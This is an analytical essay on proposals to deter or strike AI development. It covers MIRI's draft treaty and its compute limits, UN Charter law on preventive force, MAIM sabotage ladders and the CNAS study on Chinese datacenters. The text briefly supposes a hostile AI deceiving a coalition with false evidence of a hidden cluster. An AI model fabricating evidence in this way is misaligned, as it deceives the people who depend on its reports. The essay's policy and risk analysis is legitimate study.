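Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered that every law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He had wanted to be honest about this. But he distinguished lawful force from unlawful force, which he did not endorse. For example, he opposes local rules that stop people building houses, but does not think anyone should shoot the councillors who enforce them.

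He added that threatening force and then not having to use it is morally not very different from using it. This is stricter than Blitz's defence of Russell, which relies on the idea that a threat can be right even if carrying it out would be wrong. By Yudkowsky's standard, anyone who supports the treaty also has to defend the airstrikes.

He conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike an outsider. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. But he thought a ban that required every country to join voluntarily would be impossible, so he included force against those that stayed out.

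### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

Within months, others began drafting treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

Yudkowsky developed his own proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They want governments to put powerful AI chips under international monitoring, and to treat eight of the most advanced chips as the most that anyone can safely hold unmonitored. They also want governments to be ready to destroy a datacenter that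 defies the ban, even if the country that built it threatens a nuclear response.

The book's website has a sample treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would set up an international agency under a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would each have a seat, and the council would make most decisions by simple majority.

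Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised and much longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It replaced the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist. They also warned that members would give up some useful AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, that the United States would lose its technological lead, and that governments might abuse their new surveillance powers.

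#### The limits on training

The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations chips perform. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³ FLOP, because anyone can download some of the larger models and governments cannot take them back.

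These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum, and by 2025 about thirty models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they do not expect AIs trained below that level to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do.

Members would also have to put any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A university laboratory could do modest work without asking permission, but a banned run would be impractical. With the book's limit of eight chips, reaching 10²⁴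 FLOP would take four years.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about eighty times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or chips more efficient. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

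#### Checking that countries comply

Each member would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them into facilities that foreign inspectors could visit. The coalition would monitor the few factories that make advanced chips, and halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² FLOP. Members could keep using their own satellites and spies, and they would offer asylum to people who reported violations.

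Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a datacenter with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. That is good enough while training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but several years of secret research might reduce the number needed to a level that is hard to detect. To detect such research, the coalition would interview scientists and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

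The vetoes are a more serious weakness. The United States and China would both have to agree to any short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's draft therefore leaves a veto with the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, whereas the Baruch Plan would have abolished the veto over punishment.

#### Protective actions

If the council is deadlocked, a member can use Article XII, which authorises "Protective Actions" without the council's prior consent. A member may act if it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. The member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or destroy them with a military strike.

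Except in emergencies, the draft requires a member to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council before taking these actions. The member must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

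Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. A member would therefore only have to show that an illegal training run was taking place, without proving what the developers intended.

A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme.

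They note that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They spelled theirs out because they think deterrence is essential to the plan, and because written conditions may make the power harder to abuse.

#### What MIRI added in 2026

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) presents military action more cautiously. MIRI writes that governments that understood the danger might attack rival projects even without an agreement, and that the agreement would give them other ways to protect themselves. It also writes that the draft "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow strikes if other methods fail, whereas Article XII "authorizes" them. The difference in wording matters legally because countries can only acknowledge a right that already exists.

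MIRI also describes how countries might get there gradually. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The 2025 draft had already included such a plan. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference. The training limits and the provisions for military action that MIRI summarised in May match the 2025 draft.

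### Law enforcement or attack?

Defenders of the TIME article said Yudkowsky had only described how governments enforce a treaty. One compared his plan to the ban on biological weapons, and thought a country that refused to sign and then openly built such weapons could also expect a response, possibly a military one.

Critics replied that few treaties work this way. If a country breaks one, the others usually impose sanctions or stop complying themselves. One critic knew of no treaty that allowed its members to use force against a non-member that had not attacked them. Many experts in the early nuclear age expected the bomb to spread to far more countries than it did, yet governments never signed an agreement to bomb anyone suspected of building a reactor.

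The defenders have a reasonable case when the target is a member, because it knowingly accepted the limits, the inspections and Article XII. But a treaty does not bind countries that have not consented to it, so a non-member cannot violate its articles. The draft nonetheless allows action against a non-member that develops superintelligence "in violation of" several of them.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, and finds the usual comparison with non-proliferation treaties inadequate. An alliance does not need an outsider's consent to defend itself. In an essay on LessWrong, MIRI also argues that such a coalition could work without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

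This describes more accurately what would happen to an outsider, but the coalition could no longer claim to be enforcing the law. It would have to show that the datacenter threatened its members seriously enough to give them a right to self-defense, and their agreement with one another would not be evidence of that.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter makes two main exceptions, for self-defence and for action authorised by the Security Council. A group of countries can't create a third by treaty, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement.

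A country may be able to consent in advance to the use of force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention. Advance consent might help justify force against a member under MIRI's draft, but it cannot justify force against a country that never joined.

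The UN Charter's ban on threats also affects Yudkowsky's wish to announce the strikes in advance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A public warning could therefore break the Charter even if it reduced the risk of miscalculation.

#### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues cite it to argue that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions", because superintelligence could do so much harm so quickly. In the usual sense of the terms, the strikes they describe are preventive rather than pre-emptive, since a country building a datacenter is not about to attack anybody and may expect the project to benefit everyone. The *Caroline* test of necessity would be very hard to meet while the datacenter was still being built.

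A defender could answer that superintelligence makes the test obsolete. If nobody can stop a misaligned superintelligence once it exists, a state's last chance to defend itself comes before training ends, and it should be allowed to take that chance. Most legal scholars rejected a similar argument that Haynes made in 2002, and General Anderson's view of Soviet arming shows how broadly such reasoning can be applied. Even if lawyers accepted the argument, it would cover only runs that were close to producing superintelligence, not every run over 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold DeepSeek passed without harming anybody.

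#### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council has much wider powers. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise force against a "threat to the peace" before any attack has happened. Its decisions bind even countries that voted against them or were not on the Council. In 2004, it required every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, regardless of which treaties the state had signed.

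The Council could therefore declare that large training runs threaten the peace, ban them everywhere, and authorise strikes on datacenters used to break the ban. A strike on a country that had never signed MIRI's agreement would then be law enforcement in the ordinary sense. This is the best legal basis for Yudkowsky's proposal.

Such a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. If the United States and China led the coalition, they would have to persuade only Russia, Britain and France not to use their vetoes. That might be possible if the target were a small country with no powerful allies.

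But a permanent member could veto a resolution against its own datacenters or an ally's. Russia, which builds the GPU cluster in Yudkowsky's example, could do this, and so could the United States or China if they broke the agreement. The Council could probably authorise force only against countries with little ability to build superintelligence, unless a stronger country moved its project there.

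On LessWrong, eva b proposes that middle powers jointly deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, partly through trade restrictions. The Security Council veto is less of an obstacle to that plan, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is generally understood to cover armed force and not economic pressure. The veto would be a serious obstacle if the middle powers wanted permission for a strike.

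#### The precedents

Yudkowsky's precedent for attacking a country outside a treaty was Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. One critic supported the raid but pointed out that it was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was also attacking a country that had.

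Scher and colleagues cite more recent cases. In 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet malware to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Security Council did not expressly authorise any of these operations, though the Americans and British claimed that earlier resolutions covered Desert Fox. The cases show that powerful countries sometimes attack weapons programmes without permission. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the cases are weak precedents for the strike on a nuclear power that Yudkowsky was prepared to accept.

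He answered the charge of advocating violence by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force. But a strike on a nuclear-armed permanent member of the UN Security Council would probably be unlawful, so he would have to defend it by its consequences alone. He could still argue that it was the only way to survive, since he also said that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force is not always wrong.

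### The objections of 2023

#### Brinkmanship

One critic reversed the threat, asking readers to imagine that Xi Jinping concluded AI was about to destroy humanity and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombed the datacenters in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the Americans would comply at under 1 per cent. They would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in once would bring more demands. They would probably speed up their AI research to defend themselves, and hide their datacenters. China would then have to back down or risk nuclear war, with the danger from AI at least as great as before.

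In the formula for Russell's ultimatum, this puts r, the chance of refusal, above 0.99. Defenders replied that a threat from most major powers would be much harder to dismiss than one from China alone, that smaller countries would probably shut down their datacenters when asked, and that the coalition would try diplomacy and sanctions first. These are good reasons to expect a lower r in most cases, but they are less convincing for a nuclear-armed country that has already resisted diplomacy and sanctions, which is the case where an airstrike could start a nuclear war.

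The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better choices, such as spending billions or trillions on making AI safe and cutting a defiant country off from chips and the internet. With these alternatives available, the strike condition allows less harm. MIRI's draft partly reflects this point by putting sanctions before force, though members can skip them in an emergency.

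Another danger is false evidence. A hostile AI, or a government with a grudge, might persuade the coalition that a country was hiding a cluster that did not exist. The United States made a similar mistake about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The draft requires "credible evidence", but each member judges the evidence for itself, and the council's review may come only after an airstrike.

#### Too little evidence for so grave a risk

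VICE mainly objected that Yudkowsky had weighed an imagined danger against a real one. It argued that people have seen what nuclear weapons do, while AI systems were "stochastic parrots" with no mind of their own. It considered AI's real harms more ordinary, such as fraud and police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail.

The description of AI is now badly out of date. Scher and colleagues note that by late 2025, models could solve hard exam questions, and some large technology companies claimed that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. But greater capability doesn't necessarily mean that AI will kill everyone, and VICE was right that nobody has observed the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts.

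Others disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the probability of doom. One opponent of the strikes was frightened of AGI and supported a treaty. He thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 per cent. He put it below 20 per cent, as he believed most AI experts would, and called the plan "absolutely insane" at those odds.

Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. This is a strong argument for a ban but a weaker one for a particular strike, because the relevant probability is then the chance that the targeted datacenter will cause the catastrophe.

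Suppose that bombing a nuclear-armed country has a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war, and that such a war would be a fifth as bad as extinction. The expected harm is 0.02, counting extinction as 1. If the datacenter is almost certain to cause extinction and the strike would halve that risk, the expected benefit is about 0.5, and the strike is worth it. If the datacenter has only a one-in-fifty chance of causing extinction, halving that gives a benefit of 0.01, and the strike does more harm than good. By MIRI's account, a run just over the limit would probably fall into the second case, since the limit is set low to leave a margin of safety. Article XII requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, but it is hard to know whether that would restrain a frightened government.

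#### Damage to the cause

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears thought the article would discredit them. They worried that AI companies would stop listening, that the public would remember only the airstrikes, and that people would ignore later warnings if nothing terrible happened for several years. Others disliked that a prominent figure was arguing for extreme measures based on his own estimate of the risk, when most experts' estimates were much lower.

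One reader showed the article to four friends who did not work on AI to see how they would react. The first could not easily see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing development drastically because experts were worried. The second also wanted safeguards, but found the article overwrought. The four friends' reactions were milder than many had feared, though four people are too few to show how the wider public would react. Within days, the article also came up at a White House press briefing.

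Support for a ban has grown since then. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. The statement did not mention force. The TIME article evidently did not make a ban unthinkable, but its influence on the signatories is unknown.

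## Threatening or striking a rival state's AI projects

Under MIRI's draft agreement, any country that bombed a datacenter would already have given up large training runs itself. Since 2025, some American writers have considered a different use of force, in which one state attacks another's AI projects to avoid falling behind and may keep building its own. This comes closest to the argument of 1950 because it concerns the balance of power between the United States and its main rival, now China.

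### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the great powers already deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI, because each can foresee that its rivals would sabotage an aggressive bid for dominance before it succeeded. It calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

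A state has two reasons to act against a rival's AI project. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and become strong enough to threaten the survival of other states. The state does not need to know which will happen, because it loses either way. The argument for attacking early therefore does not depend only on the commitment problem, which applies only if the rival controls its AI. But the two losses may not be equally bad. Someone who would accept a high risk of war to prevent human extinction might accept only a much lower risk to prevent Chinese or American dominance.

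Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. The first state to start this process might soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch, as in Bostrom's example of the project with a six-month lead.

They described a ladder of possible responses. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building and where. It could then secretly sabotage the project, using insiders or hackers to tamper with the training data or the model so that it performed badly. The developers might not realise why. The next step would be an open cyberattack, for example on a datacenter's cooling system or a nearby power plant. They thought it would probably be unnecessary to destroy datacenters with missiles or bombs, but leaders might consider it if the cyberattack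 failed. At the top of the ladder, states could threaten targets unrelated to AI, or go to war more generally.

The threat depends on datacenters being hard to protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a state could not defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would add years to construction and cost much more. Trying to protect a datacenter would also warn rivals that the state expected them to object.

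They thought governments could make this arrangement safer by telling each other how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a general war. They said governments should also build large datacenters far from cities, and distinguish projects aimed at dominance from datacenters that merely run consumer services. Inspections could help show which was which, perhaps with AI doing much of the checking to protect commercial secrets.

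"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed MAIM partly in response to calls for the United States to build superintelligence first through a government-led project like the Manhattan Project. The paper argued that China would notice such a project and would not wait for it to succeed. It also expressed doubt about a worldwide moratorium, because countries would find it hard to check that others were complying.

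They wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and they did not call for attacks on datacenters. But they also advised governments to find out how well they could disable a rival's project by cyberattack, and to improve that ability if necessary. These positions are consistent, because a threat that a state cannot carry out is unlikely to deter anyone. A government that followed their advice would also acquire the means for a preventive attack, which later leaders might decide to use.

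The claim that MAIM already exists is hard to support. Any state with missiles can hit a datacenter, but deterrence also requires the other side to know what will provoke an attack and to believe that the attack will come. No major government had publicly threatened such an attack when *Superintelligence Strategy* was published in 2025. The paper described something closer to a vulnerability that governments could turn into deterrence.

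### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful bid for dominance is worth G to the state that makes it, and that the state loses S if its rivals stop it. If t is the chance that they stop it, the bid has a negative expected value only if

t > G / (G + S).

In nuclear deterrence, the attacker's possible loss, S, includes the destruction of its cities. If that loss is 99 times as large as the gain from victory, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent deters an attack. Under MAIM, a state that fails mainly loses its project and may be able to start again. If that loss is a quarter of the possible gain, the chance of failure, t, has to be above 80 per cent to deter the state from trying.

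That is difficult, because the rivals have to discover the project in time, be willing to attack it, and succeed. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, t is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, and the state would still make the bid. Within weeks of the strategy's publication, critics had questioned all three steps.

#### Unclear red lines

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, AI policy researchers, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that MAIM lacks the clear trigger that nuclear deterrence had. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but a bid for dominance through AI may look like ordinary commercial progress for years, and the same chips can be used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*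 (2025).

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examined what would have to change for the threat to work. MIRI was more sympathetic to the aim than the other critics, since it also wants states to stop one another from building superintelligence. But it thought that waiting for an intelligence recursion would leave a rival too little time to detect the process, decide that it was real and prepare an attack while the AI was improving quickly. In MIRI's view, states would need to draw the line earlier and agree on ways to see whether anyone was approaching it.

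The earlier the line is drawn, the less reason rivals have to risk a war when a project crosses it, because a project further from superintelligence is less likely to cause a disaster. A government could therefore cross an early line and expect its rivals to do nothing. If they did attack, they would more often hit a project that had never been dangerous. A supporter of MAIM could point out that leaders lived with vague thresholds throughout the Cold War, and that some uncertainty can make both sides cautious. But uncertainty has this effect only if the state building the AI thinks it may be close to the line.

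#### Threats that are hard to believe

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that a government would carry out the more violent threats. That government would have to attack the territory of a nuclear-armed state that had not attacked anyone, based on a forecast about AI. The state building the AI might reasonably expect its rival to hesitate.

Threats of cyberattack are easier to believe, because states already carry out such attacks against each other, but AI projects can also recover from them more easily. If hackers ruin one training run, the developers can repair the damage, improve their security and start again, and the attacker may have revealed how it got in. MAIM therefore combines credible threats that may only cause a delay with more destructive ones that a rival may not believe. It works best when a modest delay is enough, for example when the two sides can use the time to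 reach an agreement.

#### No assured retaliation

The critics argue that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being hit. Both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that no first strike could destroy all of them. Each could therefore wait for clear evidence of an attack without losing its ability to retaliate.

A state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. If it waits too long, the rival's AI may be able to defend the datacenters or disable the weapons aimed at them. The state may also lose its chance if the rival buries its chips or expels a spy. Any sign that the opportunity is closing gives the state a reason to attack sooner. The planners of NSC 5440 worried about the same pressure on the Soviets.

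The builder can also retaliate. After losing a datacenter, it would still have its armed forces and could attack the other side's datacenters. That prospect makes a first attack less attractive, which is good for peace but makes the threat to attack less credible. Threatening more than the project would increase S and make deterrence easier in theory, but it would also mean threatening a wider war.

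These criticisms are strongest against the comparison with mutual assured destruction. They do not show that sabotage would never happen or that fear of it has no influence. A government planning a secret AI project might well consider that its rival could discover and damage the project. But if deterrence often failed and states then attacked each other's projects, the result would resemble a series of small preventive wars.

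### *Superpowers and AGI*

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that advises on defence and foreign policy. On 27 August 2026 it published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security for Joe Biden when Biden was vice president. The study assumes AGI is about to arrive or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. In September, news outlets in several countries reported that the think tank wanted to bomb Chinese datacenters.

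#### What the study recommends

The study's summary, which does not mention bombing, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, which might prove unworkable. It describes China's motives as mixed. Chinese policy is giving AGI more priority, but AGI is not, and may never become, the guiding ambition there that it is in Silicon Valley.

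Stokes divides the future into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. He warns that these phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is gradual or hard to observe.

Two of his nine recommendations attracted most of the attention. One is to rehearse when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The remaining seven are more conventional and include denying China American technology, opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and improving ways to measure progress towards AGI.

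Stokes discusses attacks when considering what a state could do if it had fallen behind. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he writes that such a state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or hacking. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option is bombs and missiles, which he says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The MAIM ladder has much the same order.

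Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, quotes Stokes as writing that conventional weapons could destroy datacenters, but that bombing them would cross a threshold that the United States and China had never crossed. The article also says he does not consider how China would respond. That criticism seems too harsh, since according to other coverage he warned that strikes could lead to a general war and told officials to take this into account.

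Stokes nevertheless goes beyond listing what a losing state might do. According to press accounts, he wants Washington to consider strikes if China makes a surprise breakthrough, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. American agencies would have to decide which sites to hit and with which weapons. He is proposing that they plan for an attack, and governments plan for many wars they do not intend to fight. Still, an exercise about when to intervene implies that a president might reasonably decide to do so, whereas Truman's government publicly disowned the idea of preventive war.

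#### What Stokes said on 3 September

Stokes discussed the study at an online event a week after its publication. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that he wanted the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, among others, to examine how Washington might disrupt Chinese efforts to build AGI. He wanted them to start by assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

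He compared this with the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned about the new weapons and worked backwards from the science to policy. At least one outlet attached this remark to his written sentence about the threshold that bombing would cross, making it seem that he had been discussing the details of an air raid.

His request for intelligence standards is sensible even if one opposes strikes. If officials decide in advance what evidence they would need, they may be less likely to act on a rumour during a crisis. But they may then look for evidence that meets the standard, as critics accused the American government of doing before it invaded Iraq.

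#### What the headlines said

TechRadar's headline quoted Stokes as saying that the United States should bomb the datacenters. Dir.bg's headline said he recommended bombing them if the Americans lost the race. Azernews was more careful and wrote that he had urged the United States to "prepare extreme measures". An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), recast the study as a proposal for strikes. An AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD says that such entries do not represent its official views.

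The headlines focused almost entirely on the study's discussion of missiles. CNAS's own newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), did not mention missiles and said only that Stokes considered how the competition would play out and what choices and risks the two sides would face.

Much of the study argues for caution about force, although it became famous for the option of a strike. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, the United States would lose less by letting China have it first than advocates of a strike need to assume. If AGI's arrival is hard to observe, the United States could attack too early, when the danger was remote, or too late.

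### The Chinese response

An editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the study "highly inflammatory". It said that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism", and promised that China would "not let this fantasy succeed". An editorial is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do than a government statement.

Global Times reported that the study considered a "preemptive strike". Such a strike would be preventive, because Stokes was discussing an attack on China before it had AGI.

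The newspaper also misread Stokes's remark about working backwards from the science. He was describing how officials should learn about a new technology, but the newspaper thought he was admitting that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. It had better grounds for taking the study seriously, since one of CNAS's founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy in the White House, and the think tank has long advised the government on China. The newspaper feared that ideas like these could reach government in the same way.

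Its strongest argument was that no country's infrastructure is safe if precedent allows a state to attack supercomputers, chip factories, power grids or communications hubs whenever it considers them a strategic threat. The same objection applies to General Anderson's definition of Soviet arming as an act of war.

观察者网 (Guancha, 2026), a Chinese news site, put "reckless in the extreme" in its headline and wrote that the study used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, had already said that striking datacenters over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

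TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American datacenters. In 2026 Chinese companies were still some months behind American ones, so the options Stokes describes for a state that has fallen behind applied to China, as did most of his reasoning. If both governments prepared such plans and learned of each other's, each would have more reason to hide its projects and to worry about being hit first. Fearon's gunslingers are in that position, so a rivalry that began with preventive motives could leave each side ready to pre-empt.

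### What would push a state to attack

Other researchers have studied when leaders would be tempted to attack. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how competition over AGI could affect the risk of conflict, including one by Fearon. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have developed a framework for judging what would increase or reduce the pressure for a preventive attack.

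The framework compares what leaders expect if they let a rival continue with what they expect from an attack. The pressure to attack grows if they foresee a large and lasting shift in power, are confident that it is close, and think an attack would stop it or delay it for a long time. It is greatest when they hold all these beliefs at once. It falls if the rival can rebuild quickly or retaliate severely, or if their own state has a good chance of catching up. A race to AGI therefore does not make a preventive attack inevitable.

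These considerations correspond closely to the strike condition. The expected shift in power determines L, confidence in the forecast determines p, the length of the delay affects e, and retaliation is part of C. In the framework, the decision also depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is a month from superintelligence, or hold back because it has not noticed that its rival is that close.

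Beliefs about these terms can also reinforce each other, which is easy to miss when the terms are multiplied. Someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly will probably also expect it to bring more power and leave less time for diplomacy, while someone who expects a gradual arrival is likely to doubt both. Two advisers with the same intelligence reports could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how quickly AI can improve itself.

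The United States was under fairly little pressure to attack in 2026. It was already ahead, and the risks of attacking a nuclear-armed rival to protect that lead would have outweighed the benefits. The pressure would rise sharply if American officials received intelligence that China was about to overtake them. Governments have misjudged such timing before, as American officials did with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

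RAND has already run a crisis exercise much like the one CNAS recommends. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential*, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. The participants, led by a simulated National Security Advisor, must then advise the president. RAND ran the scenario six times.

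The twelve-month target would put great pressure on a real government, much as NSC 68's warning about 1954 did. But an intelligence report that China had adopted the target would be little evidence that China could meet it. Burdette and Demelash's framework is useful here because it separates the rival's ambition from its chance of success, and both from whether an attack would help.

Leaders may find it easier to start with sabotage they consider harmless. A cyberattack costs less than an airstrike and is easier to deny, so it meets the strike condition at a lower probability of disaster. If it fails, however, the rival will be more suspicious and better protected, and the attacker may feel it has to escalate. The ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe gives governments alternatives to bombing, but they could still end up bombing after a series of steps that each seem reasonable.

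### Restraint

One way to avoid this is for both states to stop trying to reach superintelligence first. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, suggested a limited version of this to a US House committee in June 2025. Beall (2025) told the committee that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived". He still wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but he favoured a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if the two sides could verify it.

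In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall called proposals to bomb datacenters "irresponsible rhetoric" and said they were spreading in capitals around the world. He expected the temptation to attack first to grow as more governments realised that AGI could bring a permanent strategic advantage. Stokes has a similar concern about that advantage, but the two disagree about whether to plan for strikes.

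Whether restraint can last depends partly on what each government wants most. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. In a simple two-player example, each government can either race or hold back, and both would rather hold back together than race together. If each also thinks that racing alone would probably end in disaster for itself, it has no reason to break an agreement as long as it can see that the other is keeping it, so inspections might be enough. If each would most like to race alone and win, it will be tempted to cheat even when the other is honest, and inspections will need to be backed by a penalty.

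Evidence about the risk of misaligned AI could therefore encourage restraint more than threats do. It could persuade a government that winning is not worthwhile, which would move the two countries from the second situation to the first. But both governments would have to be persuaded at about the same time. If only one became frightened, it might hold back while the other continued, or conclude that it had to attack.

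Talks can begin before the two sides agree about any of this. CNAS noted in August 2026 that prospects for diplomacy had improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A channel lets a government ask about a suspicious project before deciding that the project must be destroyed, although it does not limit either side's AI.

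### The AGI Rideout strategy

RAND has also proposed a way to reduce the danger without an agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it and American progress can continue even if they attack. Mueller was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM in 2025.

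The name comes from nuclear strategy. If a force can survive an attack well enough to retaliate, its commanders can wait to see whether a warning is real. Eisenhower's planners wanted to protect American bombers for this reason.

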